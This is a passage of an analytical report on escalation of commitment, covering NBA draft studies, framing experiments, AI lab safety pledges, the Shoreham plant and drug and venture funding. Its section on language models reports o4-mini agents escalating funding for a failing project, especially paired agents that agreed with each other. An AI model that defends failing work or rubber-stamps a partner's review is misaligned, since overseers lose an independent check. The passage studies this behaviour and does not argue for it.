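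The fourth study used professional basketball, where employees' performance is public. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns selecting new players in an annual draft, so a team that selects a player early gives up the chance to pick somebody else and usually pays a higher salary. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, studied players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts. They tested whether draft position still predicted playing time after they controlled for performance, injuries, trades and position on court.

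Draft order affected players' time on court for at least five seasons. Each place earlier in the draft brought a player about 23 extra minutes in his second season and about 14 in his fifth. The first player drafted would therefore play roughly 640 more minutes in his second season than an equally productive player drafted twenty-ninth, in a league where few players exceed 3,000 minutes a season. Teams also kept their early picks longer.

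Camerer and Weber doubted that this was escalation and expected the effect to disappear under better controls. The worst teams get the earliest picks, so their new players may play a lot because the substitutes are weak. Teams may also play famous players because fans want to see them. Finally, teams may have known things about a player that his statistics did not yet show, in which case his draft position would be useful evidence of his ability.

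They collected data on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts and first reproduced the original result, finding a similar effect of 22 minutes of playing time per draft place in the second season and 11 in the fifth. The effect remained when they added measures of the available substitutes and an independent expert's pre-draft ranking of the players.

In their strictest test, Camerer and Weber first predicted each player's current performance from his earlier statistics and his draft position, so that the prediction included whatever useful information the draft position held. They then checked whether draft position still predicted playing time after accounting for predicted performance. The remaining effect was about half the size, at 14 minutes per draft place in the second season and 2 in the fifth, and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons. As they acknowledge,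 teams could still have been too optimistic about their picks at the start, or too slow to change their minds.

Whatever its cause, the remaining effect is weak evidence for personal self-justification. General managers usually lead the choice of players, while coaches decide who plays, so the person giving a disappointing player more minutes is often not the one who picked him. A team that traded for a player did not use its own early pick on him, so his draft position should give it less reason to play him. Camerer and Weber checked for this, but found that trades did little to explain the effect of draft position. The result looks more like an organization's reluctance to waste an early pick than one person's need to justify a decision.

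Later research on the NBA is divided. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, studied 409 players from the 1995 to 2005 drafts, when first-round picks received guaranteed three-year contracts and second-round picks generally did not. They looked for a sudden change in playing time between the last picks of the first round and the first picks of the second, and also at the end of the "lottery", the especially prominent picks at the top of the draft. Neither first-round nor lottery status increased playing time, and in a few comparisons the players with that status played less.

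This result counts against the idea that guaranteed money makes teams play people who don't deserve the court time. But a commitment that grew gradually with every draft place would produce no sudden change, so Leeds and colleagues could have missed the kind of effect that the earlier researchers measured. University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a study that used salaries instead of draft position and found that the higher-paid of two equally good players got slightly more playing time. On balance, teams probably do favor expensive players a little. NBA teams have public statistics after every game and are under strong pressure to win, so one would expect such a bias to be small there. AI labs get much vaguer feedback on whether a safety technique works.

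### When continuing feels like doing something

In Staw's experiment, supporting the failing division meant giving it new money, and this may be partly why participants supported it. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) argues that bad news makes people want to act, whatever the action is.

They tested this with a version of the radar-blank plane scenario. A manager has spent half of a $10 million budget when another firm launches a similar product with a much better design. In one version, the project will close unless the manager acts to authorize more money. In the other, the company has already approved the whole budget, and the project will continue unless the manager acts to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

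In all four experiments, people were more willing to continue when continuing was the action than when it was not. Average willingness was 57 versus 40 in the first experiment, 54 versus 45 in the second, and 50 versus 39 in the third. The fourth asked people to decide again after imagining how they would feel about success and failure, and the final averages were 54 versus 44. The pooled difference was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53.

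All four experiments used the same hypothetical project, and Feldman and Wong caution against drawing strong conclusions from it. If the result holds more widely, requiring teams to apply for new funding every year might make renewal more attractive to a manager who wants to respond to bad news, because renewal becomes the active choice. The experiments don't show that labs should let projects continue automatically, since participants in both versions had to make a decision. A lab could keep the annual review and make stopping an active choice too, by asking managers to choose between renewing the project and moving its staff to a specific alternative. Sleesman similarly advises asking whether to continue or pursue something else, instead of whether to continue or quit.

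### Language models in Staw's experiment

AI labs are giving a growing share of their research to AI agents, which might also defend failing projects, so human psychology no longer covers every case. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials of investment tasks based on Staw's, all run with o4-mini, an OpenAI language model from April 2025.

In 2,000 of the trials, the model made the decisions alone, in the same four conditions as Staw's students. After bad results, it gave the division an average of $4.65 million of a possible $20 million when it had made the first choice itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. After good results, it gave a little over $14 million either way. The model followed the results much more closely than people did, and responsibility for the first choice made it slightly more inclined to withdraw. But when the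 model was responsible, it was also warned that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have encouraged caution.

In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it supported putting more into a successful one in only 5.6% of trials, so the result is limited evidence that the model resists escalation.

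The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. In each of 500 trials, the pair was responsible for an earlier investment that had gone badly and exchanged three rounds of messages before the final allocation. When they were equals who had to decide jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%). When one was a vice president with sole authority and the other only gave advice, they escalated in 115 of 249 (46.2%).

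The difference between the two arrangements is very large, but its cause is unclear. Every pair had made the first investment and received bad results. Without pairs that had inherited the investment, Barkett and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were defending their own choice or just agreeing with each other about the plan in front of them. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It lists the average share of money going to consumer products as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal ones, exactly the same as the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 0.73 over all the trials, but the paper gives 0.487. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 99.2% rate is better treated as a sign of a possible problem than as a reliable estimate of its size.

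In the last 2,000 trials, a single model played a finance executive with a strong personal motive to continue. The executive had championed a declining division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues did not run the same task without these pressures, so they could not tell which of them mattered. The stock options also give the executive a selfish but forward-looking reason to continue, which is a conflict of interest rather than escalation.

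o4-mini is far behind the models that labs use now, so none of these percentages should be applied to current research agents. The more useful lesson is that the same model behaved very differently depending on its role and on whether it had a partner. A lab that tests an agent alone may learn little about how a team of such agents will treat a failing project. And if one agent reviews another's work after helping to plan it, the lab may be getting agreement when it wanted an independent check.

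Responsibility is easier to remove from an AI agent than from a person. A research lead can't forget having proposed a technique, but a lab can give the project's results and remaining costs to a fresh copy of the same model without saying who made the earlier decisions. The fresh copy may miss things the original agents learned, so the lab shouldn't follow its advice automatically. But if it recommends stopping and the original team wants to continue, the team should be able to name the facts that explain the difference.

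## Public commitments and reputation

A research lead who proposed a technique in a private meeting can drop it without many people noticing. If the lab has announced the technique publicly, dropping it gives outsiders evidence about the judgment of everyone who backed it. People may then continue a failing project to protect their reputations, even if they can readily admit the mistake to themselves. AI labs make many public announcements about research programs, safety and the conditions under which they would stop building more powerful systems. In several of the best-documented cases, labs dropped what they had announced, despite the strong pressure one would expect such announcements to create.

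### How changing course can hurt a reputation

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut published a model of this problem in 1989. A manager picks a project and later learns, before anyone else does, that switching to another would be better. Talented managers are less likely to pick the wrong project. Outsiders can't observe talent, but they can see whether a manager switches, and future pay depends on how talented they think the manager is.

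Suppose half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers pick the right project 90% of the time and the others 60%. If everyone who picked the wrong project switched, a quarter of managers would switch. Of those, 20% would be talented, compared with 60% of the managers who kept their first project. Switching therefore makes a manager look much less talented, so a manager will keep a losing project if switching would reduce their future pay by more than their share of the project's losses.

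Outsiders may come to assume that every manager hides mistakes. They then learn nothing about a manager's talent from seeing the manager keep a project, and they put the chance that the manager is talented at 50%. But they would still treat switching projects as an admission of a bad pick and lower their estimate to 20%, so a manager can still benefit from hiding a mistake.

The result depends on the manager knowing something that others do not. If the bad news were public, outsiders would lower their estimate to 20% whatever the manager did next, so continuing would not protect the manager's reputation. A 1993 experiment by Harrison and Harrell supports this part of the model. People were more willing to continue an unprofitable project when they had private information about it and a personal incentive to carry on.

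*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models managers who make a series of investment decisions. Managers keep receiving private information about how much to invest, and able managers receive more accurate information. An able newcomer has good reason to depart from what everyone expected, so a bold first decision looks like a sign of ability, and newcomers exaggerate their decisions to appear able. Later the incentive reverses, because an able manager's earlier decisions used accurate information and should rarely need a large correction. A large correction therefore suggests that the manager was never very able, so experienced managers change course too little.

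In a hypothetical lab, everyone expects a new safety technique to justify a team of 10. A new research lead has evidence that it justifies 14 and asks for 16. Two years later the evidence justifies only 6, but the lead cuts the team to 11. A successor with the same evidence might cut it to 4. Both are trying to appear quick to learn, although the first lead looks stubborn and the successor looks rash. The model also implies that experienced managers respond too weakly to good news, so the caution it predicts is not limited to failing projects.

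Nobody has tested either model in an AI lab. The condition about private information probably holds there, because a lab's researchers usually learn of a technique's weaknesses long before outsiders can.

### Saving face before an audience

Experiments suggest that people respond to this kind of pressure. In 1979 Fox and Staw had business students play an administrator whose policy was failing. The students committed more to the policy when they believed their job was insecure and their superiors had resisted the policy from the start. Admitting failure would be most embarrassing under these conditions, although an insecure administrator might also have gambled on a recovery just to keep the job.

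Audiences may encourage persistence by admiring it. Staw and Ross (1980) asked people to rate administrators in written cases who either kept to one policy or changed policies as results came in. Participants gave the highest ratings to administrators who persisted through bad results and eventually succeeded, and practicing managers favored them more strongly than students did. A leader whose project is failing can become a hero only by continuing, which makes a small chance of success more attractive than it should be.

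Political scientists have studied the penalty for backing down. In a survey experiment by Tomz (2007), Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to use force and then did nothing than of one who had made no threat. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that the penalty shrank when the president explained the reversal by pointing to new information. Both experiments used imaginary crises. If the results also apply to AI labs, a lab that abandons a public commitment can limit the damage to its reputation by giving a good reason. This is helpful when the reason is true, but the audience often can't check whether it is.

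### Goals, methods and limits

The effect of a public commitment also depends on what the lab has committed to. A lab may commit to a goal, such as making very capable AI systems do what people intend, or to a method for reaching that goal, such as a particular safety technique. It may also commit to a limit on its own conduct, such as not training a more powerful model until its security is good enough.

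A lab with evidence that a method does not work has good reason to drop the method, but it can keep the goal. Goals deserve more patience, because the failure of one method is weak evidence about whether the goal is worth pursuing.

Limits need different treatment, because a limit is supposed to hold when the lab would prefer to ignore it. Suppose a lab expects ten occasions on which a model is ready before its safeguards are. Launching anyway would gain the lab 5 units each time, but on two of those occasions it would also do 40 units of harm. A lab that could identify those two would launch only on the other eight and gain 40 units. If commercial pressure leads its managers to judge every occasion harmless, the lab will launch all ten times and lose 30 units (50 − 80). A rule against launching without safeguards yields 0, which is worse than perfect judgment but better than judgment under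 pressure. The rule will still look like a mistake on eight of the ten occasions, because launching would have done no harm.

Managers who apply the forward-looking rule to each occasion separately will therefore tend to abandon a limit that is worth having. They should ask whether the limit does more good than harm across all the occasions when it might apply. A lab can still be right to drop a limit, perhaps because it was badly designed or because a better one is available. But a change in circumstances is a poor reason to drop it if the change is the pressure the limit was meant to withstand.

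### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its Claude models. The company defined levels of dangerous capability and tied each to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If its models were about to reach a capability level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development and deployment.

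The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 until the pledge ended sixteen months later, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The company was most likely to want an exception in that situation.

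The table lists the main changes that affect the policy's limits, most of them from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Effective | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Requires a pause if safeguards lag behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broadens the exception; doubles the time between evaluations to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level one level ahead |
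| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports and a public list of nonbinding goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research, and that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review |
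| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; narrows access to unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic gave technical reasons for the early changes, and some of the changes were probably improvements. Its page of policy updates still includes an admission from October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That is plausible, but the company still responded to a missed requirement by relaxing it, and outsiders can't easily distinguish that from giving way under pressure.

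The limit held at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers that screen both users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that the policy had pushed it to develop these safeguards and that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It also counted as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

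In the same announcement, Anthropic described two disappointments. It had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about when AI was becoming dangerous, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second disappointment was that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic added that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

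Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the most direct appeal to competition. The company argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.0 therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved stronger protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to its recommendations for the industry.

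This forward-looking argument could well be correct, but competition was not new. Anthropic had rivals in 2023, and the exception in its pledge shows that it had already considered them. The difficulty of measuring capabilities is better evidence that Anthropic had learned something, though it supports clearer or more cautious thresholds at least as well as it supports removing the pause. Anthropic said it had applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure.

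The timing also matters, because people can judge a limit more fairly before it applies to them. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. Yet on February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, which Anthropic was close to crossing, and kept a higher one. Anthropic gained little immediately, since crossing the old threshold would have obliged it to publish an analysis of the risks from misaligned models, and it was already publishing something similar voluntarily.

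Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also noted that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. But they credited the new Risk Reports with covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally and with explaining why it goes ahead despite the risks. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow.

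Their point about honesty is strong, but it implies that the original pledge was misleading. As they acknowledge, many people had understood it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. They also describe a problem with the old pledge that resembles the one in Kanodia's model. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any limit will have this weakness if its trigger depends on the private judgment of the company it restrains.

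The current policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it cannot. In the more familiar situation, where several labs have similar capabilities and at least one is less careful, Anthropic has promised to explain its decision and get its board's approval, but not to delay.

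Within nine months of version 3.0, Anthropic determined that it had reached the threshold for automated research, which is roughly the point at which AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company made this determination in a filing on November 10, 2026, based on the models it expected to build, and that its newest released model had not met the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking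 that the models had not crossed a threshold of 2. A result this close to the threshold supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity.

Anthropic recommends that companies at this threshold have security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, including most state-backed ones. It has not committed to following that recommendation unilaterally. Its own plans include research on stronger security, logs of all critical development work and an outside review.

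### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down later that month, although it no longer had a general pledge to pause. In September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking. The main step, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment.

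Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to extend it. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced his company to pause its own training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

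The delay to pretraining seems to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this delay. It expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks if the wait is kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure is not independent support.

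These estimates measure lost time, but Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work. The delay could be worthwhile if the weights are much harder to steal in January than in November, even if it barely changes the date of any milestone. The quoted passage gives a date and a purpose but no test that the company's security or alignment must pass before training begins, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the delay achieved anything.

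Some readers doubted that the delay was a real pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to measures that required a larger sacrifice, especially the transfer of researchers to safety work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees. This is better evidence of sincerity than a change of date, because those people can no longer work on making models more capable. Critics who accept that the measures are real still find them far too small. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 near a cliff in thick fog.

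Reputation may have contributed to the delay. After his September essay, Amodei would have looked inconsistent if nothing had changed at Anthropic. On November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) drew attention to this inconsistency by reporting METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei attributed the delay to higher standards, and outsiders cannot tell how much the criticism contributed. The concern for consistency that keeps managers committed to failing projects could also lead a company that has called for a slowdown to slow down.

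### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Besides setting a goal, OpenAI was limiting its own choices, since the pledge was supposed to protect the team's share from other uses.

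By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for more. This was hard to prove because the pledge did not specify how much the team should receive in any given year.

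OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups and said this would integrate safety work more deeply across the company. A lab could have good reasons for such a change, but outsiders cannot check them without knowing how much staff time and computing power went to the same problems before and after. OpenAI has not published those figures.

OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The small team helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so its closure is only weak evidence about technical safety research. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganization and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

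### Too much commitment or too little

By themselves, these cases show too little commitment. Anthropic removed a limit on its own conduct as its models approached the higher levels, and OpenAI reportedly failed to supply most of what it had promised. Neither company seems to have been trapped by its announcement. The models of reputation can help explain this. Secrecy lets managers continue failing projects, but it can also let a company quietly abandon a good one. OpenAI's allocation of computing power was private, so the company could break its promise without public embarrassment until people left and talked.

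Broken promises also attract more attention than kept ones. Anthropic did put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of its new nonbinding goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. Nobody has made a fair count of how often labs keep their word, which would have to include many such cases.

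More seriously, the failing course of action might be the race to build ever more powerful AI, in which case dropping a limit would be a way of continuing it. Amodei acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that rivals copy its safety practices. Leading gives the company more influence, but it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

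If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's strategy is a mistake, but it is escalation only if the company is continuing for backward-looking reasons. Its published reasons concern the future, including the benefits of AI and the danger of leaving the technology to authoritarian states. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but this is not a stopping rule because it doesn't specify a result that would trigger it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is persisting for good reasons or because it has too much of its identity invested in the strategy to give it up.

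## Funding, contracts and rivals

A project can also keep going because of who pays for it, what contracts its owner has signed and what competitors might do, even when nobody has a reputation to protect. The best-studied example is a nuclear power plant on Long Island that cost more than $5 billion and never sold any electricity.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied the Shoreham plant because almost all earlier research on escalation had concerned individuals rather than organizations. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. By 1976 the estimate was $969 million, and the magazine *Rain* (1977) reported that LILCO was about to raise it another 20% and was postponing completion almost every year. By 1980 the projected cost was $2.2 billion. Mazza (1980), in the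 New York *Daily News*, compared this with an original estimate of $261 million, which may date from after LILCO enlarged the design in 1968. General inflation explains little of the increase, since American prices rose a bit less than fourfold between 1966 and 1989.

Ross and Staw concluded that the case supported a model in which different forces sustain a project at different times. At first, the project's prospects sustain it. Demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10% a year, and federal officials were urging utilities to build reactors. Once results disappoint, psychological forces such as self-justification matter more. Social forces grow as the dispute becomes public. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, 15,000 people demonstrated against Shoreham, and stopping would have looked like surrender. Later, the organization comes to depend on the project.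 LILCO had put so much money into one plant that writing it off threatened the company. Finally, outside groups such as regulators and the rest of the industry develop their own reasons to want the project finished.

This order is plausible, but one case can't establish it. Several of the forces were present at Shoreham at the same time, and the researchers knew how the project ended.

LILCO may also have been unlucky. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* blames changing federal requirements and organized opposition for much of the delay and expense. Pindyck, an economist who used the nuclear plants of the 1980s as an example, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the cost of finishing a project. A company can find out how much work the project will take only by building, which is a reason to continue for a while. Outside factors such as wages and regulation change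 whether or not the company builds, so uncertainty about them is a reason to wait. If changing rules caused most of the overrun, LILCO had a good reason to suspend work until they settled, which weakens the defense that it was unlucky.

The 1980 decision looks worse than the later ones. LILCO cannot have spent more than the $2.2 billion it was then projecting for the whole plant, so more than half of the final cost was still avoidable. It also did not expect to bear all of that cost. New York's utility regulator said it would make the company pay for any "imprudent steps" it found in the construction. Customers would pay for whatever the regulator accepted as prudent, so the plant was cheaper for LILCO than for Long Island.

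In 1983 the local county decided that it could not safely evacuate residents after an accident, and the governor told state officials not to approve any evacuation plan from LILCO. The company finished the plant anyway in 1984. By then it had a better case for persisting, because it had already spent most of the money and a working plant would have been worth a great deal. Even a modest chance of a license may have been worth pursuing.

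In 1989, LILCO finally agreed with New York State to give up the plant. A state agency, LIPA, took it over. LIPA puts the plant's final cost at nearly $5.5 billion. LILCO received one dollar for it, but Long Island customers paid most of the cost through their electricity bills. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*, notes that the federal regulator issued an operating license six weeks after LILCO had agreed to give the plant away.

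LILCO could afford to abandon Shoreham because others absorbed most of the loss. The prospect of a rescue usually encourages managers to continue bad projects, but LILCO would receive this help only if it ended the project, so the help encouraged it to stop.

### When refinancing a bad project pays

LILCO's customers could not easily refuse to fund it. Economists call a related problem a soft budget constraint, where a funder will refinance a failing project and everyone expects it to. János Kornai introduced the term to describe state companies in socialist economies, whose managers knew that the government would cover their losses. Maskin (1996) observes that the more decentralized economies of the West have been much less prone to the problem, though not immune.

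Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that escalation of commitment can arise without political pressure or faulty reasoning. Suppose a project needs 1 unit of money now and 1 unit later, and then returns 1.5. It loses 0.5 overall, so nobody should start it. But once the first unit is spent, the funder can either stop and get nothing or spend 1 more and get 1.5. Refinancing gains 0.5, so a sensible funder pays. The project loses money overall even though each decision is rational given what the funder knows at the time.

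In the model, a poor project gets started because its manager knows more about it than the funder does. A good project needs only 1 unit of funding, but the funder can't tell good projects from poor ones at the outset. Managers of poor projects benefit if the project is completed and suffer if it ends early, so they would not apply if they expected the funder to cut them off. The funder would like to threaten to do so, but nobody believes the threat, because both sides will prefer to continue when the time comes.

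Suppose ten managers apply, and six of them have good projects that cost 1 and return 1.4. The funder gains 2.4 in total on those six and loses 2 in total on the other four, for a net gain of 0.4. If it could commit to never refinancing, the other four would not apply and it would keep the 2.4.

The funder ignores the first unit, as the forward-looking rule requires, so this is neither a sunk-cost effect nor escalation. That changes if a project keeps needing one more unit, as Shoreham did, because a funder who accepts the same optimistic estimate five times is ignoring evidence that the next one is probably optimistic too.

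Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to spread money among several lenders. If the first lender has only 1 unit, the manager must get the second unit from another lender, who will want a share of the return. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project closely, which lowers its value. If finishing the project would now return only 0.9 units, nobody will refinance it, and knowing this discourages managers of poor projects from applying. But the arrangement also cuts off excellent projects that take a long time to pay off, so funding from several lenders tends to favor quick results.

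### Drug companies with one candidate

Managers of a company with only one product have an especially strong reason to keep it going. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, examined this using 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials are small and mainly test safety. Phase II trials are larger and also test whether a drug works, and Phase III trials can involve thousands of patients. After each phase, the company must decide whether to pay for the next.

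Guedj and Scharfstein's model adds the manager's own loss from stopping to the forward-looking rule. Suppose a Phase II trial costs 20, success is worth 100, and the drug is worth nothing if the company drops it. The trial is worth running if the chance of success is at least 20%. If the manager would lose a job or specialized skills worth 8 by stopping, the manager will run it if the chance is at least 12%. Managers at a large company lose less by dropping one drug, because they have others to work on.

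Companies with revenues under $30 million were classed as early-stage and split into those with more than $30 million in cash and those with less. The table shows how many drugs moved to Phase II within two years, and how many of those then moved to Phase III within three years.

| Type of company | Drugs in Phase I | Moved to Phase II | Of those, moved to Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
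| Early-stage, less cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

The early-stage companies' drugs also did worse in Phase II. On average, tumors shrank in 6% of patients in their trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials. For the early-stage companies with more cash, the average was only 4%.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that early-stage companies were reasonably accepting a lower chance of success for a larger potential payoff. Adjusting for market size and the novelty of the drug hardly changed the gap between early-stage and mature companies in how often they moved drugs to Phase II. The seven drugs that early-stage companies brought to market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year on sale, against $99.7 million for those from mature companies.

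A lack of money does not seem to be why young companies stopped after Phase II, even though Phase III cost about $86 million on average in an earlier sample of drugs. The companies with more cash went on to Phase III less often than those with less, and a lack of money would not explain why fewer tumors shrank.

But reluctance to stop cannot be the whole explanation. If all the companies had started with equally good drugs, pushing more of them into Phase II should have produced at least as many Phase III trials. Yet only 1 of the 41 drugs from early-stage companies with more cash reached Phase III (2.4%), compared with 22 of 139 from mature companies (15.8%). The drugs from these early-stage companies may have been worse from the start, or the companies may have been worse at developing them, a possibility that *A breath of fresh air* (2009) examined using drug projects from older and younger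 firms. Either way, companies with poorer prospects should have been quicker to stop, and these were slower. The result is good evidence of too little selection, although it rests on a few dozen drugs, and companies with more cash may have differed in other ways.

The study also can't separate self-interest from optimism, because a manager who overrates a drug behaves like one who is protecting a job. Protecting a job is a conflict of interest rather than escalation, but shareholders lose money in both cases.

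### Venture capital and later rounds of funding

In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) found that venture capital firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though the expected returns were falling. These firms seem well placed to avoid escalation of commitment, since they invest in many young companies, have a lot of money at stake and pay in rounds, so they can reconsider each time. The study combined qualitative research on how the firms decide with an analysis of American investments between 1989 and 2004.

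Falling returns don't show that any particular round was a mistake, because a smaller return may still be worth the price. Guler found that the surviving companies' prospects got worse with each round. Those prospects should have improved if later failures were rare because the weak companies had already gone.

Guler points to politics within the firms and to pressure from co-investors and from the institutions whose money the firms manage. A partner who wants to stop funding a company may have to win over colleagues who support it, and may anger a co-investor the firm wants to invest with again. Guler warns that organizational safeguards against individual bias can expose decisions to these other pressures. Paying in stages therefore gives a funder the chance to stop but doesn't ensure that it will.

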